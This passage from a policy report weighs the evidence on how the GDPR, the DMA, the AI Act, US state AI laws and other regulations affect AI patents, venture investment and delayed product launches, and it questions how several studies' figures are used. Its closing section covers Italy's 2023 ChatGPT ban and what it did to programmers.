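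*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) found a much larger effect. It counted AI patents at the US patent office from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. Countries under the GDPR produced 10.8% fewer a year than would be expected from the comparison countries. But Yoon and colleagues measured the effect from 2011, when the EU revived its plans for privacy reform, because they assumed that inventors react to an announcement. The GDPR did not apply until 2018, and few inventors in 2011 could have known what it would require.

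Deep learning also took off soon after 2011, and American and Chinese firms led its commercial development, so Europe would have fallen behind in the patent counts even without a privacy law. Yoon and colleagues got similar results when they used 2016 or 2018 as the starting date, but a gap that had been growing since 2011 would also make Europe look worse after those dates.

The 10.8% figure is already being used in the policy debate. In *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, written for the Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, Leroe-Munoz wrote that it showed what had happened seven years after the GDPR took effect, but the study's data end less than two years after the GDPR took effect.

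*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a bachelor's thesis (Rydfors, 2025), compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no statistically significant change in the number of AI patents or in the share that were data-saving. A comparison of five countries would probably miss changes of 1% or 2%, so this result is consistent with Frey and colleagues, but it is harder to reconcile with a fall of 10.8%.

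### American financial firms

Data rules may also help a company adopt AI by forcing it to organise its data. *Regulation as opportunity* (Cao and Kretschmer, 2026) studied large American lenders and payment networks. Companies with a higher market share in Europe, and so more exposure to the GDPR, increased their revenue and operating income more after the law. Five years later they also had more standardised data, had invested more in AI and had introduced more AI innovations that raised revenue.

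Cao and Kretschmer argue that companies put off reorganising their data because the work is expensive and disruptive. The GDPR required many of the same changes that AI does, such as recording what data a company holds and storing them in a consistent format. Once companies had made these changes to comply, they could use the data for AI.

The sample contained only eleven firms, so one or two unusual companies could have produced the pattern. A company that expands successfully in Europe may be better managed, and would then have adopted AI sooner anyway. Martin and von Grafenstein add that these firms could reorganise their data because of the GDPR and then use that data under looser American rules. A medium-sized German manufacturer can't use its data under those rules, and it doesn't have the legal department of a large bank.

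### Medical records and children's videos

Evidence from American hospitals shows that privacy rules can slow the adoption of a technology. Electronic medical records are more useful to a hospital if it can exchange them with others, but some states restricted the disclosure of patients' information. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker compared hospitals in states with and without such laws. They estimated that the laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by about a quarter, because hospitals gained less from having the same technology as their neighbours. In a 2011 paper they linked wider adoption to fewer deaths among newborn babies. The evidence on adoption is stronger than most studies of the GDPR can offer, because the laws varied between states and over time, and the study measured the use of a specific technology.

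European evidence on medical data is mostly anecdotal. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a German university hospital whose researchers wanted to share data but shared very little. A Scandinavian research group reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research. National rules may hinder research as much as the GDPR does. One study found that the GDPR did not reduce research using medical registries in Finland, but a 2020 Finnish law on the reuse of health data did.

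The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts collecting data from American children under 13 without their parents' consent. In September 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had broken this law. In January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos made for children, which reduced what the videos' creators could earn.

Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues measured the effect in *COPPAcalypse?* (2023) by comparing popular American children's channels with other channels. The children's channels produced 13% less content, and their views fell by 22%. Besides the loss of advertising revenue, YouTube's removal of comments and notifications from children's videos may also have contributed to these declines. Some creators switched to videos for older audiences, which they could still fund with personalised advertising.

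## Venture investment after new rules

A start-up that expects to lose data or pay for compliance also has to convince investors that it is still worth funding. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them at a profit years later, so they care about future rules as well as current ones. For example, a start-up with a 10% chance of being worth €100 million, and that will otherwise fail, is worth €10 million today, ignoring interest. An even chance that a new law would cut the €100 million to €80 million reduces today's value to €9 million. An investor who would have paid €9.5 million would no longer invest at that price, even though the law has not been passed.

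A fall in venture deals reduces innovation only if the lost investment would have led to innovation. The best evidence that venture capital increases innovation comes from a change in American pension rules, which Josh Lerner describes in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment*. In the late 1970s the Department of Labor clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital, and the money available rose sharply for reasons unrelated to new inventions. Samuel Kortum and Lerner used this increase to estimate that a dollar of venture capital led to three to four times as many manufacturing patents as a dollar of corporate R&D.

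That figure is an average from American manufacturing decades ago. The deals that a privacy law deters may be less productive than average, because investors probably drop the least promising deals first.

### The fall in European deals

Most claims about the GDPR and venture capital go back to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman combined the deals listed in Crunchbase and VentureXpert from January 2014 to April 2019, so their data end almost a year after the law began to apply. They compared EU start-ups with American ones, and separately with start-ups in a group of other countries that included China, India and Israel.

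After May 2018, EU start-ups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month than the American trend implied, according to INFORMS (2021), the association that publishes the journal. The comparison with the other countries gave a similar result. Some groups lost more than the average:

| EU start-ups | Monthly deals relative to the US |
|---|---|
| All | −26.1% |
| Businesses that rely more on data | about −31% |
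| Up to three years old | −30.3% |
| Raising early-stage funding | −34% |

Start-ups that sell to consumers also lost more deals than those that sell to businesses. A privacy law should hurt data-heavy and consumer businesses most, so these differences support the view that the GDPR was responsible. The larger losses among young firms are weaker evidence, since investors who become cautious for any reason tend to avoid companies without a track record.

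*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) also looked at first funding rounds, which often determine whether a company gets started. These fell by 17.8% overall, by 22.7% for consumer businesses and by 12.4% for those selling to other businesses.

The EU's adoption of the GDPR in 2016 had little effect on investment overall, but deals with consumer start-ups had already fallen significantly before the law began to apply in May 2018. Investors in these firms, which were the most exposed to the law, therefore seem to have reacted early. Others may have waited because start-ups often depend on Google, Facebook or Apple, which announced how they would apply the law to outside developers only in the last weeks before that date.

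*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), the first version of the study, found that the decline began a few weeks before 25 May. Leaving May out of the comparison increased the estimated fall in weekly deals from 17.6% to 22.8%.

### Relative and absolute losses

These percentages measure how far Europe fell behind, but people often quote them as if European funding had shrunk by that much. ITIF's *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018) put the drop at more than 50%. The think tank seems to have multiplied two results from the first version of the study, 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, both relative to the United States (0.824 × 0.604 = 0.498). But the 39.6% is a change in logarithms, which converts to a fall of 33%. A direct estimate of the total money raised showed a fall of only about a quarter.

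The total invested in EU start-ups stayed flat from 2017 to 2018, while the totals in America and elsewhere rose by 50%, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*. That difference alone would put European investment a third below the American trend. The number of European deals fell by about a third, according to AdExchanger, so fewer start-ups shared the same total.

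ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) describes its figure as relative to the United States. But 26% matches the published estimate of the fall in the number of deals up to April 2019, not in the amount invested since. ITIF also cites a cumulative funding gap of $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024. That period begins three years before the GDPR applied, when Europe was already behind.

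### American investors in Europe

If uncertainty about the law caused the decline, investors who knew least about European regulators should have pulled back most. Jia and colleagues found this pattern. Relative to American start-ups, EU start-ups closed 22.2% fewer deals with investors from outside the EU, 15.8% fewer with investors from other EU countries and 12.1% fewer with investors from their own country.

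These results came from a second paper, which Jia, Jin and Wagman first circulated in 2019 as *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*. They renamed it in 2025 and have since revised it again. In the June 2025 version, they reported 20.6% fewer EU deals led by American investors. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13%, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

The newest version, by Jin, Leccese, Seo and Wagman, uses a stricter method, the triple difference. It compares Europe with America twice, once in industries that depend heavily on data and once in those that depend on it less. If, for example, deals in data-heavy European industries fall 30% behind their American counterparts, while deals in other European industries fall 10% behind, the method attributes only the difference, roughly 20%, to the GDPR.

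This removes the effect of anything that harms all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy, but not the effect of an American boom concentrated in data-heavy industries, such as the AI boom.

With this method, Jin and colleagues found a 19.2% relative fall in European funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. Some of the start-ups may still have received American money, because this category excludes any round with a European investor. The June 2025 version suggests that this happened, since rounds with any American investor fell by a smaller 15.6% and joint rounds became more common, mostly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led.

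The lead investor usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking before a deal. Jin and colleagues found that American investors led fewer European rounds and invested alone less often, even after allowing for how active each investor was in those roles. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they also found that the distance between a European start-up and its lead investor shrank by 14%.

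Losing an American lead investor can make it harder for a start-up to find a foreign buyer. Large European investors are also scarce. The EU has had 11 venture funds of more than $1 billion since 2013, compared with 137 in the United States.

Estimates of how much money Europe lost are less consistent than estimates of how many deals it lost. The 2021 summary reported that the average deal by a foreign investor shrank by 41.9%. In the June 2025 version, the total invested in American-led deals fell by 13.2%, less than the number of deals fell, which implies that the average deal grew. The two versions define foreign investors differently, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal. The June 2025 estimate that the EU lost $1.58 billion a year in rounds with American investors is therefore much less reliable than the finding that Americans made fewer deals.

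### Other explanations for the gap

Jia and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the estimates are too high if investors diverted deals from Europe to America. The June 2025 version gives some reason to suspect such a diversion. After the GDPR, deals that American investors made without European partners increased in the United States and decreased in Europe.

Jia and colleagues compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma. Each country can attract capital by keeping its data rules lax, even if every country would be better off with strict ones.

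A boom outside Europe could produce the same gap even if no investment was diverted from Europe. The gap also appears when Europe is compared with countries other than the United States, so an American boom alone cannot fully explain it. But investment grew quickly in those countries too.

Brexit is another possible cause. The 2018 and June 2025 versions count Britain as part of the EU because the GDPR applied there. Britain was due to leave the EU in March 2019, so American investors had reason to hesitate to invest in British start-ups regardless of privacy law.

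The effect also weakened with time. Jia and colleagues estimated that EU deals involving American investors fell by up to 26% in the first ten months, but by only about 15% at the end of 2019. Investors were apparently adapting to the law. If they had only postponed their deals, a period with more deals than usual should have followed, but none had appeared when the data ended. The pandemic then disrupted investment on both continents, which made later comparisons much harder.

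European venture funding, including Britain's, more than doubled in 2021 to a record of around $100 billion. The GDPR did not stop investors from backing European companies when money was plentiful. But American funding also roughly doubled that year, so the record is little help in estimating how much Europe would have raised without the law.

Large European AI deals have continued since the AI Act became law. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, of which €1.3 billion came from the Dutch company ASML. Two months earlier, the heads of both companies had signed the letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act. American investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, joined the round but did not lead it. The American developer Anthropic raised $13 billion in the same month. Mistral's deal shows that the Act did not put off every investor, but smaller companies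 without its reputation may have had more trouble raising money.

### What the missing deals would have produced

None of these studies followed the start-ups that failed to find an investor. Some may have raised money elsewhere, grown from their own revenue or moved to America. Others may have closed, and some of those would have failed anyway. Without tracking these start-ups, nobody can say how many products or patents the missing deals would have led to.

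In the first version of their study, Jia and colleagues made a rough estimate of between 3,604 and 29,819 lost jobs a year. They calculated how much less money EU start-ups up to three years old had raised, then divided that shortfall by the amount such firms raise per employee. The range is wide because Crunchbase lists only size brackets for each firm's staff, such as 1 to 10. The estimate doesn't account for other work those employees would have done or any new jobs in compliance.

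Jia and colleagues added that less investment could benefit society if it stopped harmful companies from getting started. European start-ups working on privacy and data security received 50% more investments a month after the GDPR's announcement, although AdExchanger reported that there were too few of them to make up for the losses elsewhere.

### When legal clarity attracts investors

A new law can also end uncertainty. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires cryptocurrency exchanges and similar firms to obtain a licence, which lets them operate throughout the EU. In a master's thesis, *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding*, Soares (2026) compared European start-ups covered by the law with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. The law raised the European firms' quarterly funding by an estimated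 7% to 9%.

Late-stage funding rose by 14% to 17%, while early-stage funding did not change significantly. One would expect this if the licence reassured investors but cost too much to help the smallest firms. The law could therefore have increased total investment without helping new companies to start.

The comparison is weak because the other places were also changing their rules. Hong Kong began licensing trading platforms in 2023, and American regulators sued several large exchanges that year. If those lawsuits frightened investors away from California, European firms would look better even if the EU's law had not helped them. The EU's licensing rules for exchanges also applied only from the end of 2024, so the data cover only about six months under them.

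Lerner studied a court ruling that reduced companies' legal risk. In 2006 the American cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that stored customers' recordings on its own servers instead of in their homes. Television companies sued for copyright infringement and won in 2007, but an appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008. Any business that stored customers' files on remote servers had faced a similar threat, so the ruling mattered to the whole cloud computing industry.

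Lerner compared venture investment in 243 cloud companies in the United States, where the ruling applied, and the EU, where it did not:

| Average investment per quarter | Early 2006 to mid-2008 | After the ruling, to end of 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +41% |
| EU | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +27% |

Lerner estimated that the ruling brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. Yet American investment rose by only $53.7 million a quarter, or $537 million over the ten quarters. If it had grown by 27%, as in Europe, the extra investment would have been about $180 million.

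Lerner's figure is higher mainly because most of the analysis uses cloud companies' share of all venture investment. Total investment fell during the financial crisis, so using the share means assuming that cloud funding would have fallen with it. But cloud computing was a fast-growing new industry that might have escaped the slump even without a favorable court ruling. Europe is also a poor comparison because cloud investment there averaged only $7 million a quarter, so a single deal could noticeably change the average.

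Lerner then used the earlier finding about patents to estimate that the extra money was equivalent to $2 billion to $5 billion of ordinary R&D. That estimate assumes that cloud start-ups turn investment into inventions at the same rate as manufacturers did in the 1980s.

The Cablevision ruling and the crypto-assets law both clarified the rules, but only the ruling also reduced what companies could be liable for. Its effect on investment therefore does not measure how much investors value certainty alone. A clear ruling against Cablevision would also have ended the uncertainty, but it would probably have driven investors away.

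### Liability for what users post

The Cablevision study is also one of the few studies of how investors respond to platform liability, a website's legal responsibility for what its users upload. The possible liability grows with every upload, often long before the company makes a profit, so investors may judge that one lawsuit could wipe out their stake.

The technology industry paid for much of this research. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) commissioned Lerner's study and a later European one, and presented them as useful to policymakers considering more copyright liability for sites with user-generated content. Lerner's study was also part of the campaign against two 2011 American bills that would have made it easier to act against websites over pirated material. Protect Innovation's *The Economics of SOPA and PROTECT IP*, a packet of documents opposing the bills,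 included it alongside a letter from venture capitalists and a study by the consultancy Booz & Company of early-stage investment.

Congress dropped both bills in early 2012, so nobody could check whether investors would have done what they threatened. People who own shares in websites also have an interest in predicting that liability will drive investors away.

The EU's Digital Services Act largely keeps platforms' existing protection from liability for illegal posts they do not know about, and adds duties such as handling complaints. For investors, the act may resemble the crypto-assets law, with higher compliance costs but one set of rules for the whole EU.

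## Legal uncertainty and delayed product launches

Even a company with the money, data and investors for a new product may hold it back because it doesn't know what the law will require. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 130 under a light rule or 80 under a strict one, and the two rules are equally likely. Investing now returns 105 on average, a gain of 5. If the firm will learn the rule in a year, it can wait and then invest only if the rule is light. Waiting gives it an even chance of gaining 30 and no chance of a loss. That is worth 15 on average in a year's time, or about 13.6 today at a discount rate of 10%, which is more than the gain from investing now, so the firm waits.

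If the firm knew the return would be 105, it would invest at once, because waiting would shrink its gain from 5 to about 4.5. The firm therefore launches without delay under a known rule that removes most of the profit, but an unknown rule with the same average return delays the product by a year and may prevent it altogether.

| What the firm knows | What it does | Expected gain today |
|---|---|---|
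| The rule is light (return 130) | Invests now | 30 |
| The rule is moderate (return 105) | Invests now | 5 |
| The rule is strict (return 80) | Never invests | 0 |
| The rule will be light or strict | Waits a year | 13.6 |

The firm would have to be at least 88% sure of the light rule before investing now became the better choice.

Uncertainty is worse for the public than for the firm in this example. Leaving the legal question open is worth 13.6 to the firm, while a moderate rule is worth 5, so the firm prefers the uncertainty. The public would get the product immediately under the moderate rule, but if the firm waits, there is only a 50% chance that the public gets it, and then a year late. A company that complains about uncertainty may therefore still prefer a delay to a clear answer it dislikes.

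Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm can't recover its money, expects the legal question to be settled soon and loses little by being late. If a rival's head start would cut the later return from 130 to 110, waiting would be worth about 4.5, so the firm would invest now. AI developers compete to release models first and can withdraw a chatbot within hours, so uncertainty should delay their launches less than it delays a new data centre. But a developer that withdraws a chatbot can still be fined for the months when it was available.

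### Is uncertainty the larger obstacle?

In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, an article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue that unclear rules do far more damage than regulation itself. They consider the evidence on regulation, including the GDPR, mixed, but find that studies of uncertainty consistently link it to less investment, research and patenting. Their examples include medical devices, where the first product of its kind takes about a third longer to get American approval than later ones, and nanomedicine, where unclear rules slow the move from the laboratory to practical use.

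This evidence is stronger for the claim that uncertainty is harmful than for the claim that it is more harmful than regulation. Comparing the two would require a study that measures both in the same industry, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite none. Consistent results also don't mean the effect is large, since a small effect can appear in every study, while a law can have a large effect in one industry and none in another.

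Some of their evidence is also only loosely related to regulation. One study is about uncertainty over monetary policy, which affects innovation by making it harder for firms to borrow. Uncertainty also tends to rise in recessions, when firms cut research for other reasons.

In practice, the effects of a legal requirement are hard to separate from the effects of uncertainty about it. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite the shift from radical to incremental innovation after the GDPR as an effect of regulation, then suggest that it may partly reflect uncertainty about how to comply. Makers of new medical devices face unclear approval requirements only because the law requires approval. Either clearer guidance or a weaker requirement would shorten their wait.

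By the end of 2019, European venture deals had not surged to make up for those missed after the GDPR. This fits a lasting drop caused by the law at least as well as it fits a temporary pause.

Lawmakers can't remove all uncertainty without making rules rigid. Companies know exactly what a detailed rule requires, but the rule may suit only today's technology. Broad principles leave room for new designs, but a company can't tell from them whether its own design is acceptable. Meyers and de Streel favour principles for digital markets, but warn that leaving the hard questions to regulators' guidance can just delay certainty. Such guidance is often long and cautious, and it usually covers one law at a time, so a company may follow the privacy regulator's advice and still not know what another regulator expects.

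Companies can also treat guidance as compulsory. The European Commission has indicated that it may examine AI developers more closely if they do not follow its voluntary code for general-purpose models. Meyers and de Streel think guidance should be a safe harbour, which would protect companies that follow it from penalties but leave others free to comply with the law in another way.

Postponing a law can create new uncertainty. The EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards, which industry helps write, were not ready. Meyers and de Streel worry that companies will now work slowly on future standards in the hope of another delay. Firms that expect a delay also have less reason to prepare, and their lack of preparation strengthens the case for granting one.

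### State laws and federal attempts to override them

Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 American states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Differences between state laws raise costs, but they don't by themselves give a firm a reason to wait, because it can read the laws and decide whether the American market is worth the expense. Uncertainty comes from laws that a court, a legislature or the federal government may change before they take effect.

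Colorado's AI law is an example of legal uncertainty. The state passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The federal Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compels discrimination by race and sex and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

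xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines, because legislators might replace the law before it took effect. The judge agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the order ruled out penalties for violations up to 14 days after a decision on the injunction. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, described the state's promise as one not to enforce the law against xAI, and advised other companies to follow the case to learn whether and how they would have to comply. A company that had prepared for June might have wasted its money, while one that had not might have had to comply at short notice.

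The federal government joined the case as part of its campaign against state AI laws. Congress had already failed to pre-empt those laws (override them with a national law). The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

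In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force while companies waited to see which ones the task force would challenge. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the order may therefore itself disrupt innovation. They offer this as a warning and name no product that the order delayed.

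Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, found that both Republican and Democratic state lawmakers were passing or preparing new rules in June despite the order.

Most of the recent proposals in Congress combine pre-emption with federal duties. A draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September went further by also imposing a duty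 of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Pre-emption for three years would bring limited certainty, because a model that a company starts planning in the second year might go on sale after the states had regained their powers. The House draft's wording could also lead to lawsuits over where the development of a model ends and its use begins. Laws like Colorado's, which deal largely with how companies use AI in decisions, might remain in force.

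As of early December 2026, Congress has still not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### Case-by-case federal decisions

By mid-2026, the Trump administration was deciding which models companies could release, despite its opposition to AI regulation. In May it was running what Fortune (2026) called a kind of "ad hoc licensing process" for one model, Anthropic's Mythos.

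That month the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The White House issued a version of the order on 2 June.

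The Trump administration restricted the release of new Anthropic and OpenAI models before officials had put the voluntary review into practice. Executives called the restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, finds this ironic because technology billionaires had donated heavily to Trump after warning that Biden's safety policies would crush American innovation.

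The executives had an obvious interest in the comparison, but people outside the companies also criticised the administration. Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, told a reporter that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", a comment the R Street Institute republished in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He worried about the government singling out companies it disliked. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration, called the measures an overreaction to predictable safety concerns, according to PYMNTS.

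The restrictions were brief. *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government had approved both companies' newest models for wide release by 10 July. To get approval, the companies had dealt with threats of export controls, licensing requirements and several agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another.

The episode does not show how much of the harm came from uncertainty, because the 2026 measures were both less predictable and stricter than Biden's 2023 executive order. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but not to get permission before a release. A published law would also have delayed the models if it had required the same approvals as the 2026 measures.

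### Products that arrived late in Europe

Large technology companies have repeatedly launched products later in the EU than elsewhere and blamed EU law for the delays. The best-known cases involve the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta's Threads | July 2023 | December 2023 | DMA |
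| Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Withheld from EU developers | GDPR |
| Apple's iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Not by the end of 2025 | DMA |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | DMA |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | DMA |

A company may delay a product because the law forbids it in its current form, or because its lawyers are unsure whether it is legal and prefer to be careful. It may also delay as a bargaining tactic, hoping that disappointed customers will press lawmakers to relax the rule. Its announcement will probably be much the same in each case, so better evidence is what the regulator did, whether competitors launched similar products, and whether the company changed the product before releasing it.

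Regulators intervened most directly with Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Google made it available in 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU. In June it told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in Europe, that it would launch Bard in the EU that week. The regulator replied that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor Google's data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of privacy risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data. Google postponed the launch, supplied more information and gave users more control over their data. It released Bard in the EU on 13 July and promised to report to the regulator after three months.

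The GDPR therefore delayed Bard without prohibiting it, and Google could probably have shortened the delay by sending its documents earlier. Canadians, who are not covered by the GDPR, waited until February 2024 for Bard. Google had been fighting a Canadian law that required it to pay news publishers, so a company may leave out a country for reasons other than European-style privacy rules.

Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, is a clearer case of caution. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, blamed its delay in the EU on the complexity of complying with laws due to take effect the following year. The DMA stops the largest platforms from combining people's data across services without consent, and Threads relied on Instagram accounts. But Meta released Threads in the EU on 14 December 2023, almost three months before the company's duties under the DMA began, and let Europeans read posts without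 creating a profile. The DMA therefore did not prohibit a launch in July, and the Irish regulator had not blocked one.

Bargaining is a less convincing explanation for the delay of Threads in Europe, because Meta gave up the chance to sign up Europeans when many users were looking for an alternative to Twitter. About 100 million people elsewhere joined in the first five days.

Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU looks more like bargaining. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The next month Meta said it would not release its upcoming models that can interpret images as well as text in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It continued to offer its text models there.

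On 19 September Meta and dozens of other companies and researchers published an open letter asking the EU for clearer and more consistent decisions on using data to train AI. Six days later Meta released Llama 3.2 with a licence that barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using its multimodal versions. The French company Mistral had released an open multimodal model, Pixtral, two weeks earlier, so EU law did not forbid such models in general. But Meta held billions of users' photographs and was already in a dispute over training on their posts, so its lawyers also had a real reason for caution.

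The licence exempted people who only used a product containing the model. A company in California could therefore build an app on the model and sell it in Berlin, but a company in Berlin could not build the same app. European developers lost more than European consumers, though the developers could use Pixtral or other open models instead.

The dispute over training data ended largely in Meta's favour. In May 2025 the Irish regulator let the training go ahead after Meta made changes, and a German court refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Llama 4, released a month earlier, had the same restriction on multimodal use in the EU.

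The DMA requires Apple to let other companies' devices and apps work with the iPhone as well as Apple's own do. In June 2024 Apple said that this could force it to weaken privacy and security, and it delayed the EU launch of iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, and Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that Apple wanted to use AI to shut out competitors.

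Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones on 31 March 2025, five months after its American release, although the DMA had not changed. For most Europeans the delay was effectively shorter, because the first version worked only in American English, and Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish on the day of the European launch. German speakers in Berlin got a German version at the same time as those in New York. Apple had also offered the features on Macs in the EU since October 2024. The DMA's duties do not cover the Mac's operating system, so Apple's objection was indeed to the DMA, not the AI Act or the GDPR.

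The law may have caused more of the delay to Live Translation, which translates speech through Apple's AirPods. Apple said it needed additional engineering work to comply with the DMA, and released the feature in the EU about three months late. It continued to withhold iPhone Mirroring, saying it had found no secure way to extend the feature to other companies' devices.

In September 2025 Apple listed these delays in a statement calling for the repeal of the DMA. The Commission replied that it had no intention of repealing the law and that nothing in it required companies to lower their privacy and security standards. The DMA allows Apple to offer iPhone Mirroring in Europe if it also gives competitors the access the law requires. Apple may sincerely believe that giving this access is unsafe, but it would also lose an advantage over competing devices. The loss to customers from a missing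 feature has to be weighed against any new products that competitors build with the access.

These cases are a poor guide to how often EU law delays products, because companies chose which ones to publicise. Products that launched on time attract no attention, and neither do those that small companies quietly abandoned.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in Europe without a comparable delay, but Italy's data protection authority then stopped it there. On 31 March 2023 the authority announced that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. Italians lost access the next day and regained it in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

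Italy's ChatGPT ban was a natural experiment because it came suddenly and did not apply in neighbouring countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses the ban to measure ChatGPT's effect on programmers. It compares 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The main measure is whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program, on a given day.

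Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the share publishing a release fell by about half during the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. The study found no significant change in the same programmers' total activity, or among programmers who listed no organisation.

Releases are rare, so the fall of a half is a small change in absolute numbers. About 2.4% of these programmers published one on a typical day, and the ban reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. The Italian sample had fewer than 1,000 such programmers, so about a dozen fewer people published a release each day.

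The finding is also no longer the main result in the researchers' own revision. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the earlier paper, studies more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It compares the four working days before the ban with the first four during it, and finds no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output. However, Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a bug or dealing with a request.

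Programmers who joined GitHub in 2017 or later produced more during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not spot. It may also have distracted them.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the four weeks of the ban. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Less experienced programmers lost the most output.

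Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to observe the effect on software projects, which go through repeated rounds of writing, testing and review. Their longer period makes a lasting effect easier to detect, but it gives holidays and other national differences more time to affect the comparison. The two studies also measure output differently, so the disagreement about beginners is unresolved.

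Many Italians found ways around the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured this by comparing Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 10% over the week. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that relied on OpenAI's technology. The studies therefore measure the effect of a ban that covered one product and that many people could evade. A complete ban on AI coding tools would have done more harm, and would probably do far more today because the tools have improved so much since 2023.

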